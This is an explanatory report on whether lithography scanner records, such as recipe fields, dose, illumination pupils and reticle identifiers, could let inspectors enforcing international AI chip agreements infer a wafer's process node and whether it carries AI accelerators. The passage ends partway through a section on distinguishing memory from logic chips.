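# What lithography scanner records can show about a wafer's process node and product type

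## Why would an inspector read scanner records, and how does a scanner print a chip?

A factory called a fab builds computer chips on a disc of silicon called a wafer, one patterned layer at a time. It makes each pattern by photolithography, in which a machine called a scanner projects the image of a patterned plate, the reticle, onto the wafer with ultraviolet light. One wafer usually holds many copies of the same chip, each called a die. The scanner logs details such as the amount of light it used and the reticle it loaded.

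Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit or track the production of AI accelerators, the processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI training and inference. An inspector enforcing such an agreement has to know which wafers carry accelerators. This is hard to see from the factory floor, because a fab may make phone processors and AI accelerators on the same machines in the same week, and the sealed pods that carry wafers between machines look the same whatever they contain. The design files would identify the chips, but the fab will resist opening them because they belong to its customers and are among the most valuable secrets in the industry.

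Scanner records might be a compromise. The fab already needs them to run the line, every patterned layer adds to them, and they contain machine settings rather than the circuit itself. It is unclear how much an inspector could infer from them about what is on the wafer, even if every record is genuine.

### What proposals for chip agreements ask of fab inspectors

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of rules that fab inspections might verify: the fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or it makes only authorised designs. Inspectors would need to count chips to check the first rule and recognise what is on a wafer to check the second, which researchers have written much less about how to do.

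*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could put a rough upper bound on a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. It adds that the presence of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, would make it fairly easy to tell what kinds of chip a site can produce. These methods show only what a fab is capable of making. A fab full of EUV scanners would have the same machine count even if the scanners were used only for phone processors. The paper also proposes that inspectors examine sample chips, possibly midway through production, to confirm that they contain whatever governance mechanisms an agreement requires, but it offers no method for identifying what product a sampled chip is.

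The fullest treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. One article of the draft covers chip production. An international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication until their installation in declared data centres. Monitoring would cover the main processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor in the finished package), and the testing, packaging and assembly that follow. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

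That annex matters because, under the draft, the technical body tracks every sale of an AI chip, while other advanced chips move freely between member states. A wafer of accelerators that passes for a wafer of phone processors would therefore escape tracking from the start. The halting rule also depends on telling the two apart, because someone has to stop AI chip production in a mixed fab while leaving the phone chips running.

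Scher and colleagues take their precedent from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors stand at a factory gate, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and sometimes X-ray them. They concede that chips are harder to inspect because a chip's function is difficult to discern from its outward characteristics, although in their notes on the same article they call AI and phone chips "easily differentiated". If monitoring and the prevention of smuggling prove infeasible, their fallback is to ban all new AI chips. Even then, they write, inspectors would have to check that the remaining fabs are "only producing non-AI chips" or have closed. Classification would arguably matter more under such a ban, because inspectors would need confidence about every wafer in a fab, including those nobody suspects.

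In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define the relevant chips using the criteria in US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance per unit of die area) or its marketing for data centres. This definition is sensible for tracking finished chips but helps much less inside a fab, where nobody can run a half-built chip to measure its performance or tell from the silicon how it will be marketed. In their description of fab inspections, human inspectors use cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims, applies the agreed on-chip measures and does no unauthorised production. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, which makes it practical to put inspectors in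 all of them, but they do not explain how those inspectors would sort the wafers.

An inspector could open the chip instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the ways to check that hardware matches its disclosed design. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, strip each one layer by layer, scan the layers and verify the circuit. The paper suggests overseeing manufacturing as an alternative or a supplement. The method is meant to catch hidden flaws in chips whose function is already known, and it requires a disclosed design to compare against. It would probably also distinguish phone wafers from accelerator wafers very well, but it would expose the circuit, which the fab wants to keep secret.

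Baker and colleagues focus mainly on a later stage, the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time, and they expect verifiers to find the fabs through satellite images and non-technical means. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise concentrates on computation in data centres. One scheme in the report would install special verification hardware there and run confidential checks in a data centre that both sides have vetted. Such work starts from existing chips that the parties already recognise as AI chips, so it does not need an answer to the wafer question in the way that a production limit does.

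According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors can check nuclear agreements without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers, but it is unclear whether verification of AI agreements could protect intellectual property as well. The paper also notes that enrichment plants release telltale particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. An inspector in a fab who isn't allowed to see the chip design therefore has to look for traces in the production process, and lithography is the natural place to start.

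### How a scanner prints one layer, and then the rest

Partway through production, the fab covers a wafer, a polished disc 300 mm across, with the film it wants to pattern, such as an insulator that will hold wiring. A coating machine spreads a thin layer of resist, a light-sensitive polymer, over the film and bakes it. The wafer then enters the scanner.

The scanner finds small alignment marks from earlier layers to position the print, and maps the height of the wafer's surface to set the focus. It loads the reticle for this layer. On standard machines the pattern on the reticle is four times its final size, and the optics shrink it. A narrow slit of light sweeps over the whole pattern as the reticle and the wafer move in step, printing one exposure field of at most 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then moves to the next position and the scanner prints the same field again. A wafer fits roughly a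 hundred full-sized fields, and each field can hold one very large die or dozens of small ones.

Dose is the light energy each unit of wafer area receives, in millijoules per square centimetre. The wrong dose makes lines too wide or too narrow, so engineers tune the dose for each layer and store it with the other settings in a recipe.

The light changes the chemistry of the resist. After another bake, a liquid developer washes away the exposed areas (with some resists, the unexposed ones) and leaves a stencil. An etching machine, usually using a plasma, cuts through the openings into the film below, and the fab strips off the remaining resist. For a wiring layer, the fab then fills the trenches with metal and polishes the surface flat. Only the exposure happens inside the scanner, and it takes well under a minute per wafer.

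Then the fab deposits the next film and repeats the round with a different reticle. A leading-edge processor takes several dozen rounds of a day or more each, or about three months in total. The fab makes the transistors first, then the contacts to them, then many levels of wiring that get coarser towards the top. The reticles for one product make up its reticle set. Each new pattern has to line up with the one beneath it, and the placement error is called overlay. On advanced chips, the fab can tolerate only a few nanometres of overlay.

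The layers do not all need the same machine. What decides is mostly pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. Finely spaced lines bend light through wide angles, and a lens that fails to collect the bent light cannot reproduce the lines. Numerical aperture, or NA, measures the range of angles that the lens collects. For a single exposure the theoretical limit is

smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × NA)

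The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Their limit is 193 ÷ 2.70, or about 71 nm. A standard EUV scanner uses 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 20 nm. Fabs work somewhat above these limits in a single exposure, and can go below them by building one fine pattern in several steps, called multiple patterning.

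A scanner that can print a 30 nm pitch can also print a 300 nm pitch, so owning one proves little about any particular wafer. This is the weakness in counting EUV scanners, and a reason for an inspector to want the records of individual exposures. A fab will also typically use its EUV or immersion DUV scanners for the finest layers and older, cheaper scanners for the coarse upper wiring. A wafer's history is therefore spread across several machines, and somebody has to join the logs wafer by wafer before they describe a whole chip.

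### Process node and product type are separate questions

A process node is the commercial name of a manufacturing generation, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once corresponded to a real dimension but no longer does. For example, the tightest wiring in a chip sold as 5 nm has a pitch of about 30 nm. The name identifies a set of manufacturing choices, including the type of transistor, the permitted pitches and the order of the steps. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, develops that set once and offers it to many customers.

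Product type is what the finished circuit is for. The customer decides this, within the rules of the node, and the resulting design has its own reticle set.

A wafer's process node is not enough to identify its product. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5 nm process, and that some of the processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. For example, Nvidia's H100 accelerator and Apple's A16 phone processor are both made on processes in TSMC's 5 nm family. An inspector who treated every 5 nm wafer as an AI wafer would misclassify a large part of the world's phone chip production.

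An inspector who knows the product can't infer the node from it either. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the accelerator before the H100, on its 7 nm process, and a designer willing to accept a chip that is slower or uses more power could use an even older process. This also matters for a treaty, because a party under pressure might make accelerators on an older production line that inspectors had stopped watching.

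The two inferences also require different evidence. Settings that belong to the node should be roughly the same for every product the fab makes on it. They could therefore help show that a wafer is on the 5 nm line, but they are poor at distinguishing 5 nm products from each other. To do that, an inspector needs evidence that varies with the customer. Node evidence can still clear some wafers. If the records show a process many generations old, most agreements could probably allow the wafer to pass without requiring the inspector to identify the product.

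Product type is not always a physical property. Nvidia has sold the same die design, AD102, in both gaming graphics cards and data-centre accelerators. If an agreement covers one of these products and exempts the other, no measurement made during lithography can distinguish them, because the dies are the same at that stage.

No published study appears to have tested whether scanner records reveal a wafer's process node or product type. A test would take scanner logs from wafers whose node and product are known, hide the labels, and measure how often an analyst or a trained classifier recovers them. Fabs have the logs and the labels, but they have little commercial reason to run the test and good reason not to publish the data. Engineers do publish work that predicts overlay errors or defects from scanner data, but they already know what they are printing. The case for or against scanner records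 therefore has to rest on the optics that tie a machine's settings to the pattern it prints, public information on manufacturing processes and products, and export controls, under which officials and foundries have already had to decide which chips are covered. None of these provides an error rate, which an agreement would need before anybody stopped a production line because of a scanner log.

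## What is recorded about a single exposure?

The fullest public descriptions of scanner settings come from university fabs, which publish instructions for the students and researchers who share their machines. The fabs at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT SMFL) and the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB Nanofab) both run old machines from ASML's PAS 5500 series. RIT SMFL's *ASML Stepper* (2022) covers a model that resolves features down to 350 nm on 6-inch wafers. UCSB Nanofab's *Stepper 3 (ASML DUV)* covers one that uses 248 nm light and can print dense patterns slightly below 200 nm. Both are steppers, which expose a whole field at once, while scanners sweep a slit of light across it. Neither could print the fine layers of a modern processor.

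The instructions are still useful, because any machine that projects a reticle onto a wafer needs settings for where to print, which reticle to load and how to light it. Equivalent documents for current scanners don't seem to be public. At the vendor's request, UCSB Nanofab lets only authorised users see the full operating procedures, even for its old stepper.

### Filling in a recipe

Both fabs call the recipe file a job. According to RIT SMFL's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020), one job can hold up to 30 layers, and RIT's users put every layer of a design in the same file. A commercial fab spreads a chip's layers over several kinds of scanner, so an inspector there probably won't find one file covering the whole chip.

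The user starts with the cell, the rectangle that the machine repeats across the wafer. Its width and height include the streets, the narrow strips where a saw later separates the dies. UCSB Nanofab's *ASML System Programming* uses a 3 mm by 3 mm cell as its example. The software lays a grid of cells over the wafer, and the user can shift the grid or delete cells that would print over alignment marks.

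The user can also enter the number of dies in each cell. UCSB Nanofab describes this setting as a way to print partial fields near the wafer's edge, and advises users to leave it at 1 for small or odd-shaped pieces. An honest recipe could therefore list one die in a field that contains dozens, and an inspector might mistake that number for a count of the chips.

The user then defines the image, the area of the reticle that the machine will expose, by entering the reticle identifier, the image's size and its distance from the centre of the reticle. Movable blades cover the rest of the reticle, so one reticle can carry the patterns for several layers. UCSB Nanofab's example has two images, each 2.5 mm square and 5 mm apart at wafer scale. Both have the same reticle identifier, so an inspector would need the image position to tell which pattern the machine printed. Image size is a rougher guide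 to the field than cell size, because it only sets the blade opening. UCSB Nanofab recommends an opening slightly larger than the cell for a mostly opaque reticle and a smaller one for a mostly clear reticle.

The machine prints alignment marks before or with the first product layer, and the fab then etches them into the wafer. The machine aligns each later layer to at least two of these marks. The user chooses which marks each layer uses and can name backups in case processing damages one.

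The exposure settings come last, and the user enters them separately for each image on each layer. They are energy (the dose), focus, tilt, illumination mode, numerical aperture (NA) and sigma. For UV6 resist, UCSB Nanofab suggests a dose of 18 mJ/cm² and tells users to find their own best value by printing a test wafer with dose and focus varied across it. Conventional illumination fills a disc in the illumination pupil, while annular illumination fills a ring, which helps print finer features. The NA on the UCSB machine ranges from 0.4 to 0.63, and higher settings leave less room for focus errors. The illumination settings are the recipe fields most closely related to pitch.

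The reticle may limit which illumination settings a user can choose. Reticle makers distort the shapes on the plate so that they print correctly, a technique called optical proximity correction. The corrections available to UCSB's users assume conventional illumination with an NA of 0.57 and a sigma of 0.75. A plate corrected for those settings would probably print the wrong shapes if exposed with very different ones.

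The remaining entries are text. RIT SMFL asks users to put their name, project number or class name in the job name, and to add a comment about the job. Layers can have names or just numbers. Neither recipe has a field for the circuit or its purpose.

### What newer scanners add

The illumination settings have changed the most. Older DUV scanners shaped the light with a diffractive optical element, which a supplier had to make for each new shape. ASML's FlexRay illuminator uses thousands of tiny adjustable mirrors instead. Montgomery, then news editor of the trade magazine *Solid State Technology*, reported that it could produce a new pupil (the map of illumination angles) in minutes rather than weeks, and that a scanner could store an unlimited number of them. Kato, Scaduto and colleagues date the first installation to January 2010, at the Albany Nanotech research fab, followed by IBM's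 manufacturing plant in East Fishkill. The recipe on such a machine can call up a detailed pupil, whereas the old stepper offered a choice of disc or ring and a few numbers. EUV scanners also offer a choice of pupils. Liddle, Zimmermann and colleagues (2017), from ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss, present an EUV illuminator with different pupils for particular kinds of pattern. Some of these pupils are pairs of bright spots, and others are groups of six.

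Newer scanners can also use different settings for each field. Nikon, ASML's Japanese competitor, offers a function that sets dose, focus and levelling offsets for up to 255 individual exposures, according to Nikon Precision's *Options and upgrades*. For overlay, ASML's correction per exposure function adjusts the placement of each field separately. *Using intrafield high-order correction to achieve overlay requirement beyond sub-40nm node* tests this function on an immersion scanner, along with a correction for distortions inside the field, to see whether mass production could reach overlay below 7 nm.

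These corrections may not be in the main recipe. According to *Lithography focus/exposure control and corrections to improve CDU at post etch step*, fabs generally apply field-by-field exposure corrections through factory automation or a sub-recipe on the scanner. An inspector who copied only the main recipe would get the nominal dose but miss the corrections. Some adjustments have little to do with the product. Raaijmakers writes in the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips* that ASML has to match its EUV and immersion scanners so that layers printed on the two types line up.

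Current scanners also take many measurements before exposing a wafer. *Method for controlling a manufacturing process and associated apparatuses* (Brantjes, Cox and colleagues, 2022), an ASML patent application, describes a machine with two wafer tables that measures one wafer while exposing another. Besides the mark positions and the height map, its data can include signals about "wafer quality" from the alignment sensor. *Reticle heating feed-forward control (RHC2) on NXT:1980Di immersion scanner* describes one recent immersion model that uses sensors to measure how heat has deformed the reticle, wafer by wafer, and compensates by adjusting its lens and other parts.

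### Where each item sits

A fab's production software tracks each batch of wafers, sends it to the next machine and selects the recipe. Separate metrology tools measure the pattern after exposure. Brantjes and colleagues draw three separate data stores: one for the scanner's measurements, one for measurements that other tools take before exposure, and one for results such as overlay and linewidth. They note that a fab could combine these stores or spread them more widely.

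Process-control software uses the results to calculate corrections for later wafers. It may keep a separate history for each combination of machine, product, layer and reticle. Onto Innovation's *Practical Approaches to Photolithography R2R* (2017) gives the example of a fab with 10 steppers, 200 products, 20 layers per product and two reticles per layer, or 80,000 combinations. This matters to an inspector because a fab that organises its corrections this way must store some product identifier in its software, even if the scanner's own log has none.

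The table shows a typical arrangement. Fabs differ, and they often copy an item from one system to another.

| Data item | What it is | Where it sits | Type of record | Inference it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell size and wafer layout | Size of the repeated rectangle and its grid on the wafer | Scanner | Requested | Product type, through die size |
| Dies per cell | Number of dies entered for each field | Scanner | Requested, sometimes left at 1 | Product type, weakly |
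| Image size and position | Part of the reticle that the blades leave open | Scanner | Requested | Which pattern on a shared reticle |
| Reticle identifier | Code for the plate | Scanner and production software | Label, read by machine or typed | Product type, if someone can link the code to a product |
| Recipe and layer names | Text chosen by the fab | Scanner and production software | Label | Either, if the naming scheme is known |
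| Batch and product codes | Names for a group of wafers and for what the fab is making | Production software; the scanner may hold a batch name | Label | Product type |
| Machine and time of exposure | Which scanner printed the layer, and when | Scanner and production software | Logged automatically | Process node, through the sequence of layers |
| NA, sigma and pupil | Angles of the light | Scanner | Requested; tests measure the pupil | Process node, through pitch |
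| Dose | Light energy per unit of area | Scanner, with updates from process control | Requested; tests measure accuracy | Process node, weakly |
| Focus and tilt | Height and angle of the wafer during exposure | Scanner | Requested and measured | Little alone |
| Choice of alignment marks | Marks that each layer uses | Scanner | Requested | Process node, through the order of layers |
| Alignment and height data | Positions of the marks and shape of the surface | Scanner | Measured | Little alone; may help to match wafers |
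| Per-field corrections | Changes to dose, focus or placement | Process control and scanner | Requested | May group wafers of the same product |
| Overlay and linewidth results | Placement and size of the printed pattern | Metrology tool | Measured | Process node |
| Overlay tolerance | Largest acceptable placement error | Metrology and process-control software | Specification | Process node |

### The scanner doesn't normally hold the overlay tolerance

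A scanner's overlay data consist of corrections and alignment residuals. The tolerance for each layer, which is the largest overlay error the chip can have and still work, would be a useful clue to the process node, but it is normally a specification in the metrology and process-control software. The scanner can expose the wafer without any record of it.

Earlier processing moves the alignment marks slightly off their ideal grid, so the scanner fits a model to their measured positions. A simple model has six parameters, which describe how the whole wafer has shifted, rotated and stretched. The alignment residual is the part of each mark's displacement left over after the fit. The scanner applies the model and any corrections from process control, then exposes the wafer. After development, a metrology tool measures the overlay error. If the error exceeds the tolerance, the fab can strip the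 resist and print the layer again, as Brantjes and colleagues point out. A genuine log may therefore show two exposures for one layer, and an inspector who counted them as two layers would get the sequence wrong.

Many wafers are never measured for overlay. According to MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning*, measuring every wafer isn't feasible, so ASML wrote software that estimates each wafer's overlay error from the scanner's alignment data. This estimate doesn't show how much error the product can tolerate. A fab that makes an undemanding product on a good scanner could have very small errors and a loose tolerance.

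A scanner has its own overlay specification. A test sheet from HGP Auction for a used ASML 1250B scanner gives a limit of 8 nm for layers printed on the same machine, and results of 4.5 and 3.3 nm. Those figures describe what the machine could do and would be the same whatever product its owner was making.

### Requested, measured and typed

Even in a genuine record, a label shows only what someone typed, which may be wrong or uninformative. RIT's users name each batch themselves, and a name like "test3" is useless to an inspector even if it is accurate. In a commercial fab, labels may be the most informative items in the record, but only to someone who knows what the codes mean.

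Reticle identifiers are partly an exception, because the machine can read them itself. RIT's stepper reads a barcode as it takes the plate out of its carrier, which is good evidence that the stepper loaded a plate with that code. But people still choose the code. UCSB Nanofab's users tell the reticle maker which string to print, and at RIT, an operator whose plate has no barcode types an identifier each time the plate goes in. An inspector would want the log to distinguish scanned identifiers from typed ones.

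Measurements are better evidence of what physically happened, but many concern the condition of the wafer or the machine and have little to do with the product. The scanner takes alignment and height data from the wafer it is about to print, but dose and pupil figures may come from an occasional test. On the HGP Auction sheet, the dose test dates from December 2011 and the pupil test from July 2012. The dose was accurate to 0.377%, against a limit of 1.5%, so that machine probably delivered close to the dose requested. But whoever filled in the sheet doubted some of the numbers, including a stage repeatability of exactly zero.

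Requested settings are probably the most useful for inferring the process node, because an engineer chose them to suit the pattern and a badly wrong choice would ruin the wafer. The inspector should ask for the settings used in each run as well as the stored recipe. At RIT, an operator can change the energy, focus, NA and sigma when starting a batch, so the recipe alone doesn't establish how the machine exposed the wafer. If the pupil is programmable, the requested shape can also be checked against the measured one. *Performance of a programmable illuminator for generation of freeform sources* (Mulder, Engelen and colleagues, 2009) compares target and measured pupils in two ways, by fitting parameters to the shape and by simulating how the differences would affect the printed image. An inspector with maps of both pupils could be fairly confident about the light that reached the reticle, and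 could then ask what pattern it suits.

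## Do the illumination settings reveal the pitch being printed?

A simple formula links the pitch of a set of identical parallel lines to the best angle of illumination. An inspector who knows the pupil, the NA and the wavelength can use it to estimate the pitch. This works fairly well for a layer made up mostly of lines at one pitch. Most fine layers of a logic chip contain many pitches, so the pupil only narrows the possibilities. In either case, the estimate applies to one exposure, and multiple patterning can make the finished lines finer.

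### Two beams have to enter the lens

Fine lines on a reticle split light into several beams, called diffraction orders. The zeroth order continues in the direction of the incoming light. There is one first order on each side of it, with higher orders further out.

The lens has to collect at least two beams, which interfere to produce bright and dark stripes on the wafer. A single beam lights the wafer evenly and prints no pattern.

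The lens's range of angles can be drawn as a circle of radius 1, on the same scale as sigma. Neighbouring orders land in this circle at a distance d from each other:

d = wavelength ÷ (NA × pitch)

Pitch here means the pitch on the wafer. If the light strikes the reticle straight on, the zeroth order lands in the centre of the circle, and the first orders fall inside it only if d is 1 or less. The smallest printable pitch would then be wavelength ÷ NA, which is 143 nm for immersion DUV and 41 nm for standard EUV.

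Tilting the light allows a smaller pitch because it shifts the whole set of beams sideways, as in the model of lithographic imaging in *LithoSAGE* (Jin, Xu and You, 2026). The zeroth order can then sit at one edge of the circle and a first order at the opposite edge, a distance of 2 apart. Setting d to 2 halves the smallest pitch, which gives the single-exposure limit of wavelength ÷ (2 × NA). This limit is about 12 nm for high-NA EUV scanners, a newer type with an NA of 0.55.

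Smith, in *Forbidden Pitch or Duty-Free*, calls this the only real limitation on pitch. But Mack (2004), in the lithography advice column *Got a Litho Question?*, puts the practical limit about 12% higher, which would be 80 nm for immersion and 23 nm for standard EUV. Later results from the Belgian research centre imec fit Mack's estimate. According to EEJournal, imec printed lines in a single EUV exposure at a 28 nm pitch suitable for mass production, and at 24 nm for development work.

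### From pole position to pitch

The best illumination places the two beams at equal distances from the centre of the circle. Michaloski (2004), in *Requirements and designs of illuminators for microlithography*, explains that their paths then stay equal in length when the wafer is slightly out of focus, so the image stays sharp over a greater range of heights. The beams are d apart, so each must be d/2 from the centre. The zeroth order lands wherever the light source sits in the pupil, which gives

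best sigma = wavelength ÷ (2 × NA × pitch)

In practice the illuminator uses two bright spots, called poles, on opposite sides of the pupil. The second pole balances the image, because the zeroth order is stronger than the first. This arrangement is a dipole. An inspector has sigma and wants the pitch, so the formula becomes

pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × NA × sigma)

For example, an immersion record with poles centred at 0.89 gives 193 ÷ (2 × 1.35 × 0.89), or about 80 nm.

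A dipole also indicates the direction of the lines, because poles on the left and right suit vertical lines. With very small poles at 0.89, the first orders from horizontal lines would miss the lens at any pitch below about 320 nm. If the record shows such a dipole, the fine lines on that layer almost certainly run in one direction.

A layer with fine lines in both directions needs a different pupil, and a common choice is four poles on the diagonals. Only the part of a pole's offset that runs across the lines helps to centre the two beams. At 45 degrees, that part is sigma ÷ √2. It still has to equal d/2, so the poles must sit further out:

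best sigma = wavelength ÷ (√2 × NA × pitch)

*A method for evaluating RETs for advanced masks* (Dusa, van Praagh and colleagues, 2001), by engineers from ASML and one of its partners, starts from the same condition, that both beams are equally far from the lens axis. *Exploring the optimal combination of Ru/Ta bilayer mask stacks* (Thakare, Delabie and Philipsen, 2024) uses the dipole formula for lines and the diagonal formula for square arrays of contact holes.

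| Scanner | Pitch | Best sigma, dipole | Best sigma, four diagonal poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV (193 nm, NA 1.35) | 120 nm | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| | 90 nm | 0.79 | Outside the lens |
| | 80 nm | 0.89 | Outside the lens |
| Standard EUV (13.5 nm, NA 0.33) | 40 nm | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| | 32 nm | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| | 28 nm | 0.73 | Outside the lens |
| High-NA EUV (13.5 nm, NA 0.55) | 28 nm | 0.44 | 0.62 |
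| | 24 nm | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| | 20 nm | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Sigma indicates the pitch only when the wavelength and the NA are also known. A dipole at a sigma of 0.51 suits a 40 nm pitch on a standard EUV scanner, 24 nm on a high-NA scanner and 140 nm on an immersion scanner. The same formulas should apply to high-NA scanners, since the pupil shapes are familiar. *Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (2025), for instance, tests its design with rings, dipoles and four-pole pupils, among others.

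### Trying the formula on published settings

Dusa and colleagues published both their pupil and their test patterns, which allows a small check of the diagonal formula. They exposed 130 nm lines at pitches from 260 nm upwards, using 248 nm light, an NA of 0.70 and four poles running from sigma 0.55 to 0.85. For the middle of the poles, sigma 0.70, the formula gives a pitch of 358 nm. This is close to the middle of the range for which they preferred four poles, 260 to 460 nm, but it overestimates the finest pitch on the reticle by more than a third. They also used the same reticles at an NA of 0.63, for which the formula would give 398 nm.

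Part of the error comes from the equipment, because poles tuned to a 260 nm pitch would have to be centred at 0.96, but the apertures only went up to 0.85. The engineers also wanted to print the wider pitches. An inspector who used the dipole formula by mistake would get 253 nm, which is close to 260 nm only by coincidence.

Dipoles far from the centre leave less room for this kind of error. Mack (2002) explains that tilted light is ideal for only one pitch, usually the smallest on the reticle. Very small poles at 0.89 on an immersion scanner are ideal for a pitch of 80 nm and can't print anything finer than about 76 nm. They work badly at about 160 nm, because one beam then lands in the middle of the lens and two others near its edges, which leaves little depth of focus. Lithographers call this a forbidden pitch and ask designers to avoid it. Smith thinks "problematic pitch" is more accurate,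 because careful design of the reticle and illumination can accommodate a wider range of pitches. A dipole is therefore good evidence that the reticle contains the ideal pitch, but weaker evidence that it doesn't contain the forbidden one.

Even for a dipole, the inspector needs the whole map of the pupil. Thakare and colleagues simulated several dipoles for the same 20 nm pitch on a high-NA scanner. The useful area for each pole is leaf-shaped and stretches from a sigma of about 0.23 to the edge of the lens, with the ideal position, 0.61, in the middle. Some of their dipoles used only the inner half of this area and others only the outer half. An inspector who estimated the pitch from the midpoint of each pole would get 29 nm for the inner version and 15 nm for the outer one. They tried these variants because the best source depends partly on the material of the reticle's absorber, the layer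 that forms its dark areas. A scanner record probably doesn't include that material.

Chen, in *Revisiting Cross-Slit Illumination Rotation in EUV Lithography Systems*, notes that the pupil in an EUV scanner turns by up to 30 degrees either way between the centre and the ends of the exposure slit. Near the ends, some of the light then produces only one beam, which adds background without helping the image. Engineers can remove this light by shrinking the poles, but once the bright area falls below 20% of the pupil, the illuminator starts wasting light and the scanner slows down. The recorded pupil may therefore be a compromise between image quality and wafers per hour.

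Some EUV pupils are asymmetrical. Light reaches an EUV reticle at an angle, and the thickness of the absorber can shift the images from the two poles relative to each other. *Extending 0.33 NA EUVL to 28 nm pitch using alternative mask* (2021) studies single-pole illumination as one remedy on a logic metal layer. Erdmann (2024) describes another, which exposes the wafer with each pole separately and moves it slightly between exposures. The inspector can still infer the pitch from each pole's distance from the centre of the pupil, but with separate exposures would have to recognise that the two belong to one pattern.

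### Pupils for layers with many pitches

A wiring layer in a logic chip may have dense lines, isolated lines, bends and line ends that face each other, and no dipole suits them all. One compromise is to mix pupils, as in experiments described by Semiconductor Digest, where imec combined tilted light with a conventional disc in proportions that engineers could adjust.

In source-mask optimisation, software designs the pupil and the reticle pattern together. *Optimum Mask and Source Patterns to Print a Given Shape*, by Rosenbluth, Bukofsky and colleagues, demonstrated this at IBM in 2001 on a pattern of rectangles for the capacitors in DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The calculated process window, the combined room for error in dose and focus, was three to six times larger than with standard methods. The reticle did not look like the pattern it printed, and had openings that lay between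 the rectangles on the wafer. The same pupil with a different reticle would print something else.

*Patterning Fidelity Enhancement and Aberration Mitigation in EUV Lithography Through Source-Mask Optimization* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a recent version of source-mask optimisation for EUV. It uses a few representative pieces of a metal layer, because optimising a whole chip would take too much computation. The pieces include dense and isolated features, with a minimum pitch of 40 nm. The software divides the pupil into a 49-by-49 grid of pixels, each with its own brightness, and starts from four poles. It simulates the printed image, scores its accuracy and its tolerance to errors, adjusts the pupil and reticle, and repeats. More than half of the measured linewidths and dose tolerances missed their targets at first, but all of them met their targets after three cycles.

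Working back from the pupil to the pattern is much harder than inverting the dipole formula. In the model that Jin and colleagues use, the image is a sum of the images from every point in the pupil, weighted by brightness. Many different sets of brightnesses can produce an acceptable image of the same pattern. Nikon describes a case in which engineers at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries got better results with a freeform pupil (one with no standard shape) than with the cross-shaped set of poles they already used. Their immersion scanners had no freeform illuminators, so they looked for ways to match the freeform pupil. The pupil in the record may therefore depend on what the fab's machines can produce as well as on the pattern.

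The illumination setting may even depend on the individual machine. Wang and colleagues repeated their optimisation with simulated lens errors and used the pupil and reticle to compensate for them. Liddle and colleagues suggest switching a few spots of the pupil on or off after the reticle is finished, to correct small differences in linewidth between dense and isolated features.

### What a freeform pupil still shows

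The inspector could use the recorded pupil to simulate how well lines would print at each pitch in each direction. If the fab chose its settings to print well rather than to mislead, this would give a range of plausible pitches. The width of the range would depend on how much image quality the inspector thinks the fab needs, and the scanner record doesn't establish that.

One limit needs no simulation. For an ordinary reticle, the outermost light in the pupil sets a minimum pitch:

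pitch ≥ wavelength ÷ (NA × (1 + largest sigma))

The reticle corrections for the old UCSB stepper assume 248 nm light, an NA of 0.57 and a sigma of 0.75. A single exposure with these settings cannot print a pitch below about 249 nm, so an inspector could immediately rule out a layer with a finer pitch. This bound is much less useful when the pupil has light near its edge, as it does for most advanced layers, because the bound is then close to the limit of the scanner itself.

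Some phase-shift reticles are an exception. They put the light from neighbouring openings half a wavelength out of step, which cancels the zeroth order and lets the two first orders form the image. These reticles can print down to the scanner's limit with light that arrives almost straight on, and Michaloski notes that phase-shift reticles work best at a very low sigma. A small central disc could therefore mean either a coarse layer or a fine one printed with such a reticle. The weaker kind, called halftone, doesn't cause this ambiguity. Dusa and colleagues explain that it changes the strength of the beams but not their positions.

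The illumination settings often show line direction as well. If a freeform pupil has much more light on the left and right than at the top and bottom, its tightest lines are probably vertical. A pupil with strong diagonal poles is harder to interpret. Rosenbluth and colleagues point out that light far out on the diagonals tends to help when a reticle contains diverse patterns. As a layer's patterns become more varied, its pupil may look more like a general-purpose one.

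Comparing a freeform pupil with a known example would probably be a more reliable way to identify a layer than calculating the pitch. The pupil has 2,401 adjustable pixels, so two unrelated layers are unlikely to have the same map. An inspector could recognise a layer this way if the foundry optimises its pupil once, on representative patterns, and then uses it for every customer. Someone would have to supply a known example from the same process, and a match would identify the process rather than the product.

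### Does the pupil separate memory from logic?

The pupil is more helpful for telling memory chips from logic chips, which matters if an agreement also covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of a DRAM die is one small cell repeated billions of times, so engineers can tailor the illumination to that pattern.

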